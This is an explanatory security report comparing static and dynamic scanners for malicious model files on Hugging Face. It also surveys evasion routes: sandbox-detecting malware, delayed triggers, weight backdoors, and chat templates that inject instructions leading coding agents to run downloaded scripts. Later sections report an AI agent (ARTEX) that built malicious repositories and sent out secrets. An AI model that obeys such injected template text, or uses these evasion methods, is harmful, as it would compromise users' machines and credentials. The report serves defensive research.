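The rates also give every model equal weight, whether it has no users or a million. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examined use by searching code on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software, for the names of 16,977 models that Protect AI's public database had flagged by January 2026.

They found 3,757 of the models (22%) in 5,040 software repositories. The names also appeared in 1,239 Spaces, which are applications that run on Hugging Face. Other people had built 419 new models on the hub from 136 of the flagged ones.

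Many of the flagged models probably aren't dangerous. The one that appears most often in the code is a tiny model that Hugging Face made for testing its own software. The most widely used of the others is a text classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, which the database flags because its pickle could run code. Protect AI's database also includes backdoors that change a model's outputs but don't harm the host computer. In Ali and Case's check, only eight of 565 static warnings were about malicious models. Protect AI's commercial scanner may be more accurate than the free ones they used, but it would have to be far more accurate for most of the 16,977 to be malicious.

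The study is more useful for showing where a malicious model could end up. The text classifier's name appears in 449 software repositories, and five of those publish ready-made containers that include the model. Someone who installs one of these containers may never learn which model it includes.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, doesn't easily spread a payload. A developer who fine-tunes a malicious pickle model runs the payload when loading it, but saving the result writes a new file from the objects in memory, and an ordinary pickle payload isn't one of them. The new model is often still saved in the unsafe format, though. Of 24 models that people had made from the text classifier, only four had switched to safetensors.

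Nguyen and colleagues also found 553 places, excluding test files, where a program loads a flagged model in a way that matches the reported weakness. In 272 of these, the program uses a loading function that they class as having no safeguard. In another 261, it either turns a safeguard off or doesn't specify it.

Current versions of PyTorch and Keras turn their safeguards on by default, so a program that doesn't explicitly enable them may still be protected. The study counts 16 Keras programs as vulnerable because they don't explicitly enable safe mode. The number of programs actually exposed depends on which versions people have installed.

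More worryingly, none of the recurring code patterns checked the file's hash or any other proof of where it came from. If an attacker took over a trusted account and replaced a popular model, many of these programs could load the replacement the next time they downloaded the model. Hugging Face advises developers to specify an exact version of each model, which would prevent this.

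## How do static and dynamic tools compare on the same models?

Static scanners catch more of the malicious models that researchers have collected, and dynamic tools raise fewer false alarms. On one public set of 336 pickle models, PickleScan, a static scanner, caught 79 of the 84 malicious models but also flagged 16 benign ones. ModelShield, a dynamic tool, caught 47 and raised no false alarms. Most of the models ModelShield missed did nothing harmful or failed to run, so the comparison depends on whether those models should count as malicious.

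The results also depend on who runs the test. On almost the same files, Fickling missed none of the malicious models in one paper and 82 of 84 in another.

### The PickleBall dataset

Kellas and colleagues assembled the 336 models to test PickleBall, their loader, which allows each library only the functions its models need. To find benign models, they searched the 400 most downloaded pickle models whose documentation told users to load them with a particular library. They chose 16 libraries and collected 252 models, each with at least 100 downloads a month.

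Of the 84 malicious models, 82 came from Hugging Face, where Casey and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues had found them. Kellas and colleagues made the other two to get past scanners.

Half the benign models come from two libraries, the text library sentence-transformers (76 models) and the current version of YOLO (51). A tool's false-positive rate therefore depends heavily on how it treats those two. PickleBall loaded all 76 sentence-transformers models but blocked 36 of the 51 YOLO models. Its false-positive rate is 20% across all models, or 12% if each library is weighted equally.

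The sample of malicious models is probably biased in favour of static scanners. Zhao and colleagues used Fickling and ModelScan as their first filter, so a payload that both tools missed was unlikely to enter the collection. Digregorio and colleagues add that these models had been public for some time, which gave scanner developers time to write rules for them.

Other researchers have since built larger sets. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, labelled 727 pickle files from Hugging Face to test a static classifier. They object that PickleBall needs a complicated set-up and a supply of verified benign models. *DITTO* (2026), which presents another static scanner, uses 959 benign and 92 malicious models, but 336 of these 1,051 come from the PickleBall set. If those 336 include nearly all of PickleBall's malicious models, *DITTO* adds only about nine new malicious ones.

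### How the tools did in ModelShield's test

Ali and Case used the PickleBall dataset to compare ModelShield with six other tools:

| Tool | Malicious models caught (of 84) | Benign models flagged (of 252) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 | 62% | 100% | 0.77 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 47% | 98% | 0.64 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 83% | 94% | 0.88 |
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 82% | 89% | 0.86 |
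| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 1% | 2% | 0.01 |
| DynaHug | 84 | 252 | 25% | 100% | 0.40 |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 100% | 56% | 0.72 |

For PickleBall, which is a loader, a false alarm means refusing to load a benign model. PickleScan and ModelScan each raised 16 false alarms because their denylists include `getattr`, which many benign models use. ModelAudit raised 91, partly because it flagged ordinary tables of weights under a rule for a known vulnerability and flagged the names of some model parameters as dangerous functions.

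PickleScan has the highest F1 score and ModelShield comes fourth. But F1 counts a missed greeting the same as a missed reverse shell, and ModelShield's misses include many greetings.

### Why ModelShield missed 37 models

| Cause | Models |
|---|---|
| The payload only printed a message | 16 |
| The payload needed a Python package that the environment lacked | 5 |
| The payload wrote a harmless file | 4 |
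| The payload worked only on Windows | 4 |
| The payload needed another file, which was missing | 2 |
| The payload's own code contained an error | 2 |
| The payload compiled some code but never ran it | 1 |
| The payload opened a debugger and waited for someone to type | 1 |
| The file only rebuilt an ordinary array | 1 |
| The file had the wrong label and contained no payload | 1 |
| Total | 37 |

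Installing the missing packages raised ModelShield's total to 52.

Ali and Case stress that none of the 37 was a classification error, because ModelShield never passed a model after recording a malicious pattern. This is true, but for someone deciding whether to trust a clean result, a payload that didn't run in the sandbox is as much of a problem as one the tool misjudged. The four Windows payloads, for example, could still run on a Windows user's machine.

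The other 28 models did no harm in the test and probably couldn't have done any elsewhere as supplied. Excluding them leaves 56 harmful models, of which ModelShield caught 47 (84%), or 52 (93%) with the packages installed.

### Is a model that prints a message malicious?

Before running RE-MOAT on the same dataset, Digregorio and colleagues left out three Windows payloads and corrected one label. The mislabelled file was the tweet sentiment classifier that had set off ModelTracer with a harmless socket test. Ali and Case also found no payload in it, and *DITTO* rejects the malicious label after a manual inspection and a sandbox run.

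That left 80 models with the malicious label. The researchers argued that 21 of them were not malicious either: 18 only print a message, one crashes on a syntax error, one compiles code without running it, and one looks for a script that isn't there.

Files that print a message when loaded can reasonably be counted as malicious. Kellas and colleagues want to stop attackers from running arbitrary Python functions while a model loads, and these files run such a function. A genuine model does not need to print a greeting, so a hub could block these files without losing anything useful. The uploader could also replace the greeting with a reverse shell and leave the rest of the file unchanged.

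The argument against calling these files malicious is that they do nothing to the computer. Digregorio and colleagues point out that the files call `eval` to run their text as Python, but pickle already lets a file run Python code, so `eval` gives the attacker no new power. They also argue that a payload that always crashes is no threat, and that a missing script could have been harmful or harmless.

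They published results under both sets of labels:

| Tool | Original labels: benign flagged (of 254) | Original labels: malicious missed (of 80) | New labels: benign flagged (of 275) | New labels: malicious missed (of 59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 16 | 7 | 35 | 5 |
| ModelTracer | 1 | 38 | 1 | 17 |
| `weights_only` | 96 | 0 | 117 | 0 |
| PickleBall | 52 | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| Fickling | 96 | 0 | 117 | 0 |
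| RE-MOAT | 0 | 21 | 0 | 0 |

RE-MOAT makes no errors under the new labels and misses 21 models under the original ones. It can record when a model writes to the screen, so the researchers could have made it flag the printed messages, but they deliberately didn't change its boundaries.

The new labels seem too harsh on static scanners. ModelScan flagged 19 of the 21 disputed files, and relabelling them more than doubled its false alarms. But an analyst who opened one of these files would find the hidden code the scanner had warned about, and probably wouldn't consider the alarm a waste of time.

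Leaving the 21 disputed files out of both counts would be fairer. ModelScan would then have 16 false alarms and 5 misses, ModelTracer 1 false alarm and 17 misses, and PickleBall 52 false alarms and no misses. RE-MOAT would still have no errors, so its lead on this dataset does not depend on calling those files benign.

The `weights_only` setting blocked 96 models, and many of these files contain a whole model. PyTorch designed the setting to load weights, so it worked as intended when it refused them, as Digregorio and colleagues acknowledge.

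Neither paper tests the other's tool, but the shared dataset allows a rough comparison. With the required packages installed, RE-MOAT caught 59 models and ModelShield caught 52, and neither raised a false alarm. The gap of seven probably includes the four models that wrote harmless files, because RE-MOAT permits a PyTorch model to write in only a few places, while ModelShield looks for known kinds of harm. Catching those four is an advantage only if they count as malicious. Digregorio and colleagues label them malicious, but Ali and Case see no malicious behaviour in them.

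### Why the same tool gets different scores

A static scanner should give the same verdict on the same file wherever it runs. ModelScan did raise 16 false alarms on the PickleBall set in all three papers that tested it there. Fickling's results varied much more:

| Test | Malicious models missed | Benign models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits, its developer | None | 1% |
| Digregorio and colleagues, original labels | 0 of 80 | 96 of 254 |
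| Nambiar and colleagues | 0 of 2,025 | 2,025 of 2,025 |
| Ali and Case | 82 of 84 | 252 of 252 |

Fickling can check a file in more than one way, which may explain much of this. Trail of Bits tested the newer allowlist for machine-learning models. Nambiar and colleagues used a more general safety check, and describe a benign model that Fickling flagged as unsafe because it imports a PyTorch class from outside Python's standard library. Nearly every PyTorch model does that, so a check that treats such imports as unsafe will flag nearly all of them.

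Ali and Case's result is harder to explain. Fickling flagged every benign model and passed almost every malicious one, which is worse than chance. They report that it couldn't read PyTorch archives and crashed on some opcodes. That could account for the misses, but a crash shouldn't count as a pass for a malicious file and an alarm for a benign one. They may have scored every failure to read a file as an error by the tool. In the same paper, Fickling flagged all 19 malicious models in plain pickle format that ModelShield found on Hugging Face, so its score of 2 out of 84 is a poor measure of how well it reads pickles.

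ModelTracer caught all 25 real malicious models in Nambiar and colleagues' text-generation test but only 42 of 80 (52.5%) in Digregorio and colleagues' test. If it caught 52.5% of malicious models everywhere, the chance of catching all 25 would be about one in ten million, so the models or the set-ups must have differed.

The 21 disputed files account for more than half of the 38 misses, and the text-generation set may have contained few files like them. Digregorio and colleagues also ran ModelTracer as released, without changing how it handles missing libraries, but they installed the libraries RE-MOAT needed. Some payloads may therefore have run with RE-MOAT but failed with ModelTracer.

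ModelTracer missed all 18 files that print a message, which is odd because most of them call `eval`, one of its six search terms. Kellas and colleagues say the tool raises alarms on four system calls and don't mention `eval`, so the version they tested may not have searched for it.

DynaHug has an F1 of 0.9963 in its own text-generation test but 0.40 in Ali and Case's test on the PickleBall set, where it flagged all 336 models. The set includes speech and image models, so it was a poor match for a classifier trained only on text-generation models. Any tool that flags every model would score 0.40 when a quarter of them are malicious and 0.67 when half are.

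PickleScan's F1 is 0.88 in Ali and Case's test and 0.69 in Nambiar and colleagues', which makes it look little better than flagging everything. Its results by type of model give a different impression:

| Malicious models in DynaHug's text-generation test | Caught by PickleScan | Caught by DynaHug |
|---|---|---|
| Real malicious models | 23 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Models with injected payloads from real malicious models | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
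| Models with injected payloads that use obscure packages | 44 of 1,000 | 986 of 1,000 |

Nearly all of DynaHug's lead comes from models that use obscure packages. These models expose a real weakness in denylists, but the size of the lead depends on how many of them the researchers chose to make.

PickleScan raised no false alarms in this test, but that was almost guaranteed because the researchers had already removed any model that Hugging Face's scanners flagged as unsafe, and one of those scanners is based on PickleScan.

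### Attacks meant to get past scanners

Ali and Case also tested 29 variants of attacks that other researchers had published. Fifteen vary the function that the payload calls, ten vary how the file is packaged or read, and four misuse TensorFlow's own operations.

| Category | Variants | ModelScan | PickleScan | Fickling | ModelAudit | ModelShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function called | 15 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 14 | 15 |
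| Packaging or reading of the file | 10 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| TensorFlow operations | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 29 | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 | 29 |

The zeros for TensorFlow have two causes. PickleScan and Fickling don't read SavedModel files. ModelScan and ModelAudit flagged some of the attacks but gave identical warnings about benign models that used the same operations, so Ali and Case did not count those warnings as detections.

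The static scanners did worst on packaging. Five of the variants got past all of them, although a framework could still load the files. Packaging did not affect ModelShield, because it lets the framework open the file and then records what the payload does.

ModelShield's perfect score partly reflects the choice of payload. In all 25 variants that were not TensorFlow attacks, Ali and Case used a payload that reads a private key, so that it would leave clear evidence in the trace. If those files had only printed a message from within Python, ModelShield would have marked them as safe, while the static scanners could have given the same verdicts. The test is good evidence that ModelShield can detect payloads hidden by unusual functions and packaging, but it doesn't measure how often the tool would catch a payload with less obvious effects.

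A comparison on the 41 malicious models from ModelShield's main hub scan has a more serious problem, because ModelShield helped to choose the models. ModelShield gets 41 out of 41, while ModelAudit flagged 38, Fickling 33, PickleScan 23 and ModelScan 12. When the set was chosen, ModelShield had flagged all but one of the models, and GPT-5.5 had found the other. A malicious model that ModelScan caught and ModelShield missed was therefore very unlikely to enter the set.

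The uploaders also influenced the ranking. Eleven of the 41 models have "modelscan" in their names, usually beside "bypass", so their uploaders were presumably trying to defeat ModelScan in particular. Its low score partly reflects their success.

DynaHug could load only nine of the 41 models because the others weren't in PyTorch formats. Ali and Case classed four of those nine as acting only during inference, which DynaHug doesn't record. That left five models it could have detected, but it gave every model the same score.

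### False alarms in 100,000 models

About a quarter of the models in the PickleBall set are malicious, which is hundreds of times the rate on Hugging Face. Suppose instead that a hub has 100,000 models and 40 are malicious, about the rate that Ali and Case found there. The other 99,960 are benign. In its own tests, DynaHug flagged 28 of 2,004 benign text-classification models. At that rate:

false alarms = 99,960 × 28 / 2,004 ≈ 1,400

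The table applies the same arithmetic to other results, assuming each tool would catch the same share of malicious models as in its test. The figures for ModelShield and RE-MOAT use the original labels.

| Tool | Benign models flagged in the test | Expected false alarms | Malicious models caught (of 40) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 16 of 252 | 6,350 | 38 | 0.6% |
| DynaHug, text classification | 28 of 2,004 | 1,400 | 40 | 3% |
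| DynaHug, text generation | 1 of 2,025 | 50 | 40 | 45% |
| ModelShield | 0 of 252 | 0, with an upper bound of 1,180 | 22 | At least 1.8% |
| RE-MOAT | 0 of 77,951 | 0, with an upper bound of 4 | 30 | At least 88% |

The upper bounds allow for the possibility that a tool did well by luck. A tool that flags none of 252 benign models could still have a false-positive rate of up to 1.2%, with 95% confidence, which would mean many false alarms across a whole hub. RE-MOAT's bound is much lower because its figure comes from the large Hugging Face scan, though that scan left out models that needed extra software.

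DynaHug's estimate of 50 is also shaky, because it rests on one false alarm. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 275.

PickleScan's rate of 6,350 false alarms per 100,000 models is probably too high for a real hub. Every model in the PickleBall set is a pickle, while many models on Hugging Face use safetensors or other formats that contain nothing for PickleScan to flag. On Ali and Case's sample of 10,000 hub models, four static scanners together raised 557 false alarms, or about 5,600 per 100,000, so PickleScan alone can't have raised more than that.

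If an analyst spent five minutes on each alarm, reviewing even 5,600 would take about 465 hours. DynaHug's 1,400 would take about 117 hours, and its 50 would take about four hours.

### Speed and cost

Dynamic analysis takes more computer time because the tool has to load the model and usually run it. Ali and Case measured how long each tool took per model, excluding download time. The last column below is the number of seconds in a day divided by the mean time per model.

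| Tool | Median (seconds) | Mean (seconds) | 90% finished within (seconds) | Models per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fickling | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 411,000 |
| PickleScan | 0.07 | 3.26 | 4.08 | 26,500 |
| ModelScan | 2.33 | 3.44 | 4.46 | 25,100 |
| ModelAudit | 2.45 | 5.60 | 11.05 | 15,400 |
| DynaHug | 3.54 | 9.55 | 19.98 | 9,000 |
| ModelShield | 12.34 | 17.79 | 35.47 | 4,856 |

ModelShield's median run is about 200 times slower than Fickling's but only five times slower than ModelScan's or ModelAudit's. Fickling may be fast partly because it stops quickly on archives it can't read.

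Mean processing time matters more to a hub than the median, because a few slow models take up much of the day. PickleScan's median scan takes less than a tenth of a second, but its mean is over three seconds. ModelShield would process about 7,000 models a day if every model took the median time, instead of the 4,856 Ali and Case estimate.

One copy of ModelShield, running on a virtual machine with four processor cores and 16 GB of memory, could therefore probably keep up with Hugging Face's growth of roughly 3,000 repositories a day. Scanning the 3.3 million repositories already there would take the same machine almost two years, or 100 such machines about a week.

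Ali and Case recommend using static and dynamic tools together, as do Digregorio and colleagues. A hub could run static scanners first and send only the flagged models to ModelShield. Running all four scanners would limit the time saved, because their mean times add up to 12.5 seconds per model.

Fickling and ModelAudit would be a better choice for the first pass, since between them they flagged all 41 malicious models from the hub scan. Together they take 5.8 seconds per model. If they flagged no more than the 565 models in 10,000 that all four scanners did, running ModelShield only on the flagged models would add at most one second per model on average. One machine could then check 100,000 models in about eight days instead of 21, but ModelShield would never examine a malicious model that both scanners had missed.

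## What can a sandbox run fail to show?

A clean trace shows only that a model did no harm in one run, with one input, on one computer. The same model may behave differently on a user's machine. In some attacks, the model's process does nothing harmful because the model only produces text that leads a person or a coding assistant to run a harmful command.

Other methods cover many of these gaps. In the table, restricted loading means refusing forbidden functions while a file loads, as `weights_only` and PickleBall do. Monitoring means checking a model's system calls on the user's own computer whenever the model runs. "In pickles" means the protection applies only to pickle files.

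| What a sandbox run can miss | Static analysis | Restricted loading | Repeated runs | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A payload that waits for an input, date or operating system | Often | In pickles | Only if a run meets the condition | Yes |
| A payload that needs a missing package | Often | In pickles | Yes, with the package installed | Yes |
| A file too large to run | Often | In pickles | Only on a bigger machine | Yes |
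| A crash before the payload acts | Sometimes | In pickles, unless the loader has a flaw | Sometimes, in another software version | Yes |
| A payload that detects the sandbox | Often | In pickles | Only in a more convincing sandbox | Yes |
| Text that leads someone to run a command | Yes, if the tool checks chat templates | No | Only if the test includes an agent or user | Only if it covers the whole computer |
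| A backdoor in the weights | No | No | Not from system calls | Only if it leads to a harmful command |
| A change after the scan | Only if repeated for each version | In pickles | Only if repeated for each version | Yes |

Restricted loading works in so many cases because the loader blocks a forbidden function before it runs, even if the function was set to run on a later date or required a missing package. Monitoring on the user's computer works because that computer must have whatever the payload requires to attack the user. But the monitor has to block actions to protect anyone, because one that only records would report a stolen password after the theft. Digregorio and colleagues built RE-MOAT to scan files, and they recommend a faster recorder than ptrace for monitoring models in everyday use.

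### Payloads that wait

Ali and Case acknowledge that a payload may stay inactive in ModelShield if it depends on a specific input, a feature of the environment or a timer.

Inputs are the hardest of these to guess. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a language model recognises 50,000 tokens and its payload runs only when one particular token appears. The chance that a random input of 20 tokens contains it is:

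1 − (1 − 1 / 50,000)²⁰ ≈ 0.04%

A researcher would need about 7,500 such inputs for a 95% chance of triggering the payload. At one second each, that would take about two hours per model. To test 3,000 new models a day, a hub would need about 260 machines running constantly. If the trigger were two particular tokens in a row, the researcher would need over 50,000 times as many inputs.

Date triggers are easier to test for because the researcher can change the sandbox's clock. Seven runs, one for each day of the week, would trigger a payload that acts only on Fridays, but probably not one that waits for a particular date next year.

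A recording can also end before malicious code runs, even if the code delays only briefly. In one attack that started from a Hugging Face repository, described below, a script waited up to 60 seconds before starting the final program. Recording for an extra minute would cover such a delay, but it would make a typical ModelShield run, which takes 12 seconds, about six times as long.

Some payloads adapt to the operating system, including the one in two reverse-shell models that ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face in early 2025. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) explains that the payload checked whether it was on Windows, Linux or a system such as macOS, then used different code for each. A Linux sandbox could have recorded the Linux version, but a payload written only for Windows may leave no sign of harm on Linux, as happened with four of the 37 models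 that ModelShield missed. Running every model on Windows as well would solve this but require roughly twice the computing.

A static scanner can scan all the versions of the code, regardless of which one would run. It still has to detect that the code is dangerous, and it can't scan anything the payload would download later.

### Runs that stop too early

A payload that needs a package the sandbox lacks will fail, and the trace may contain nothing suspicious. These failures are unlikely to be random. People who download a speech model usually have speech libraries installed, while a general-purpose sandbox may lack them, so a payload that depends on one of those libraries would work on the intended victims but fail in the sandbox.

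Nobody can install every package in advance, so some models will fail to run, but a scanner can at least avoid calling them safe. Digregorio and colleagues left these models out of their results. A hub that publishes scan results could add a third label, such as "could not run".

The same label would suit models that exceed a scan's size limit. Weights often take two bytes each, so ModelShield's limit allows about 2.5 billion weights per file, and the limit in RE-MOAT's large scan allows about 8.6 billion. Many language models exceed both limits, and splitting one into smaller files doesn't help much because the researcher has to load all the parts to run it.

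Size is less of a problem for static analysis. A PyTorch archive normally stores its pickle instructions separately from the weights, so a scanner can read the instructions without loading gigabytes of weights. In principle, a sandbox could also run only those instructions and leave the weights blank, which would trigger most payloads that act during loading.

Crashes are hard to interpret. Ali and Case warn that a malformed file may exploit a flaw in a framework's compiled code and crash the process before it makes any revealing system calls. Such attacks often depend on the exact software version, so the same file could cause a crash in the sandbox but take over a user's computer. Restricted loading may not help, since the flaw could be in the restricted loader itself, as with the memory fault that PyTorch fixed in version 2.10.0.

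A crash can also come after the payload has run. The two models with reverse shells contained deliberately broken pickles. The pickle machine executes opcodes in order, so it would have reached the payload before the broken part stopped it. PickleScan reported an error at the broken part but did not report the dangerous functions before it. ReversingLabs found the malicious code by disassembling the pickles.

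A simple sandbox might have missed these models too. Their creators had compressed them in the 7z format instead of ZIP, so `torch.load` could not open them. A researcher who relied on that command would have recorded only a failed load. To record the attempt to open a reverse shell, they would have had to unpack the archive and load the pickle directly. The models appear to have stayed on Hugging Face for more than eight months. Hugging Face has since removed them and improved how PickleScan handles broken files.

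### Malware that checks for a sandbox

Malware can check whether someone is analysing it and, if so, do nothing harmful. In June 2026, Digregorio and colleagues knew of no model artifact in the wild that used such techniques. They therefore built no countermeasures into RE-MOAT and do not claim that it could withstand an attacker trying to evade it.

A month earlier, HiddenLayer had found malware that did check for sandboxes, in "Open-OSS/privacy-filter", the fake copy of an OpenAI model on Hugging Face. Its description was almost identical to the original's, except that it told users to run a script from the repository. The attack then went through these steps:

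1. The script displayed fake training output so that it looked like an ordinary model loader.
2. It fetched a command from a public text-sharing website and passed it to PowerShell, a Windows command shell.
3. The command downloaded a second script, which asked for administrator rights and told Windows' antivirus software to ignore certain files.
4. That script downloaded and started a program that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

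The final program checked for debuggers, the names of common virtual machine products, and the small disk, small screen, limited memory and few processor cores typical of a cheap sandbox. It also tried to disable two Windows features that security software uses to observe programs. HiddenLayer still recorded it sending stolen data out of a sandbox, so a well-prepared researcher can get past such checks.

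The case doesn't contradict Digregorio and colleagues, because their statement was about model artifacts and this malware came through a script that users were told to run. But it shows that people who attack users of model hubs already have malware with sandbox checks. By November 2026, someone had put a program with such checks inside two model files, although the program did not run when a user loaded the files.

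A payload can't easily detect ModelShield's eBPF recorder, but it can easily detect the virtual machine around it. RE-MOAT's recorder is a debugger, which malware often checks for. Such a check may expose the payload, as it did in DynaHug's small test of evasive payloads. RE-MOAT would also flag a model that read forbidden system files to learn about the computer, but a program can get some of this information directly from the processor without making a system call.

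Malware that avoids sandboxes by not running in containers or virtual machines would also miss some of its best targets. Many people run models in containers or on rented virtual machines, which often hold valuable passwords and keys. Checking for a sandbox therefore makes more sense in attacks on home computers than in attacks on model servers.

### Five models that were harmless to load

The security project malspark ran the November 2026 scan that found five malicious GGUF models on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that all five relied on their chat templates. A chat template is a short program that turns a conversation into the exact text a language model reads, and it can add instructions that the user doesn't see.

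Two accounts uploaded the models, and their attacks worked differently. The details in the table come from ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026).

| | First account (two models) | Second account (three models) |
|---|---|---|
| Program hidden in the file | Windows malware after the weights | None |
| Effect of the chat template | The model began every reply with a command | A false instruction appeared when the user's message contained "What is" |
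| Who had to run something | A user who copied the command into PowerShell | A coding agent with permission to run commands |
| Result | The command extracted the malware and started it | The agent downloaded and ran a script |
| Downloads by 27 November | 1,946 | 482 |

The hidden program could steal passwords, record the screen and webcam, and mine cryptocurrency. Nobody recovered the later stage of the second attack.

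A researcher who loaded any of these models in a sandbox would have seen nothing wrong, for several reasons:

- GGUF loaders never read the part of the file that holds the hidden program.
- The software applies the chat template when someone sends a message, not when the model loads.
- The template only adds text. Programs such as llama.cpp run it in a restricted engine that can't reach the operating system.
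- The model's reply appears on the screen or goes to the agent, as any reply would. The user or the agent then runs the command outside the model's process.

Running inference as well would therefore barely change the trace. Neither RE-MOAT nor ModelShield lists GGUF as a supported format, but both would have the same difficulty if they added it.

A broader test might work, in which a researcher connects the model to a coding agent in a sandbox, lets the agent run commands, and records the agent's system calls. This should reveal the second attack as soon as a test message contains "What is". To reveal the first, the researcher would have to run the command in the model's reply, as a careless user might.

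Static analysis found all five models more cheaply. The header of a GGUF file gives the position and size of every tensor, or block of weights, so a tool can calculate where the file should end:

hidden bytes = file size − (start of the weights + end of the last tensor)

The last term is measured from the start of the weights. Suppose the weights start at byte 6,000,000 and the last tensor ends 5,000,000,000 bytes later. If the file is 5,017,470,000 bytes long, 11,470,000 bytes are unaccounted for, about the size of the malware in this attack.

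This check works even when the extra bytes don't look like a program. The attacker had compressed one copy of the malware and added about half a megabyte of filler after the other copy. According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the files. The safetensors loader already rejects any file that its tensors don't fill exactly, and GGUF loaders could adopt the same rule.

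Chat templates are harder to judge because many legitimate ones add instructions too. The scan covered 572,184 templates without running them and might have missed attacks that were worded differently, so five is the minimum number of malicious models. The risk extends beyond GGUF because safetensors and PyTorch models also have chat templates, usually in a separate file.

The number of people harmed is also uncertain. The title of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but that is the number of downloads. The first account had altered its templates only the day before the count, so most of the 1,946 copies downloaded from it probably contained the malware without the command that starts it. Downloads had reached 2,807 by the time Hugging Face removed the models on 29 November, according to 黃 in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*.

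A monitor that follows only the model's process would miss both attacks on a user's computer. Security software that covers the whole computer has a better chance, because it would be unusual for a command shell to extract a program from a model file. It might also help against attacks that involve no model. For example, TechRadar reports that the game-cheat campaign of late November used a web page with instructions for victims to paste a command into Windows to install the cheat.

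### Backdoors and programs hidden in the weights

An attacker could get similar results without altering the chat template, by training the weights to produce a harmful command after a certain phrase. The file would contain only numbers in the expected places, so neither a template check nor the calculation of hidden bytes would find anything.

System calls can't reveal such a backdoor either, and Digregorio and colleagues exclude attacks on a model's predictions from their threat model. Researchers have to study the weights or the outputs to look for a backdoor, and they may not know which input triggers it. Testing the original model may not be enough, since researchers have made models that behave normally at full precision but misbehave after someone compresses the weights.

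If a backdoored model makes a coding agent run a harmful command, monitoring the agent could still stop the command, but monitoring won't help if the harm is that the model misreads a road sign.

Attackers can also use weights to store an ordinary program. Düzgün cites *EvilModel*, a 2021 study that hid malware in the least important digits of a model's weights, where small changes barely affect the predictions. Loading the model doesn't run the malware, so another program has to extract it. A sandbox trace of the model alone would again look normal. Malspark's cleaning tool removes extra bytes but leaves the weights unchanged, so it wouldn't remove this malware.

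### Models that change after the scan

A scan result applies only to the files that the scanner examined. The first GGUF account uploaded its two models with harmless chat templates and replaced the templates days later. The original version already contained the malware, but someone who tested only its templates would have found nothing wrong.

If a program checks a repository and then fetches its files, an attacker may be able to change them in the short time between the two steps. One of the Diffusers flaws made public in July 2026 involved this kind of timing gap.

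Specifying an exact version of the repository helps here too, because the user then loads the same files the scanner checked. A hub can also scan every new version, though repeating a dynamic scan for each small edit would take a lot of computing time.

An exact version doesn't help if the payload comes from somewhere else. The script in the fake privacy filter fetched its command from a text-sharing website, so the attacker could change the command without editing the repository. A sandbox run on Monday might execute a harmless command, and the same script might install malware on Tuesday. Monday's run would still record the connection, so it makes sense to treat unexpected downloads as suspicious even when nothing bad follows. Static analysis could also flag the script, because it passed text from a website to a command shell.

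### The AI agent that published malicious models

An AI agent apparently built, uploaded and tested the 13 malicious repositories that JFrog found in November 2026. The agent used ARTEX, a framework for testing computer security by attacking systems. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) explains that a person gives ARTEX a goal, and its AI agents plan and carry out the attack. ARTEX was made for authorised tests, but criminals and spies began using it within weeks of its release in July.

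According to ThreatRoundup's summary of JFrog's findings, the first repository was disguised as a version of Llama but contained code to steal secrets. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine, apparently as a test. It sent the agent's API key, database password and task list to Hugging Face, which is how JFrog learned that ARTEX was involved. Nobody has identified the person who directed it.

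The repository had three ways to run code on a victim's computer. The table shows which methods should have detected or blocked each one.

| Route | Static analysis | Safer loading | Sandbox run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python files named in the model's settings | Yes, with a tool that reads source code | Yes, with `trust_remote_code` off | Only with `trust_remote_code` on |
| Two pickle files | Yes, with a pickle scanner that can open both | Yes, with `weights_only` on | Yes |
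| A chat template that tried to escape its template engine | Yes, with a tool that checks templates | Yes, with the protected engine in Hugging Face's Transformers library | Only if the test sends a message through an unprotected engine |

Five hours later, the same account published the model without weights, so pickle scanners had nothing to examine. ModelTracer and RE-MOAT would not have run its Python files. ModelShield can load models through the Transformers library, but it would have needed `trust_remote_code` turned on. Among the static tools, MalHug seems the best suited.

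If a sandbox did run the payload, the trace would contain strong evidence. The code read the settings of the container's first process and looked for an access token for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers. It also collected information about the graphics card and the network. The second model looked for the folders and database settings of what appears to be a particular model-serving platform. In a sandbox without those files, the payload would steal less, but the trace would still show its failed attempts to open them.

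The connection would look less suspicious because the payload sent the stolen data to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face rather than to a separate server. It used an access token stored in the code. A monitor that allows every connection to Hugging Face, because models often download files from there, would have let the data through. ThreatRoundup recommends letting model servers download from the hub but blocking them from uploading to it.
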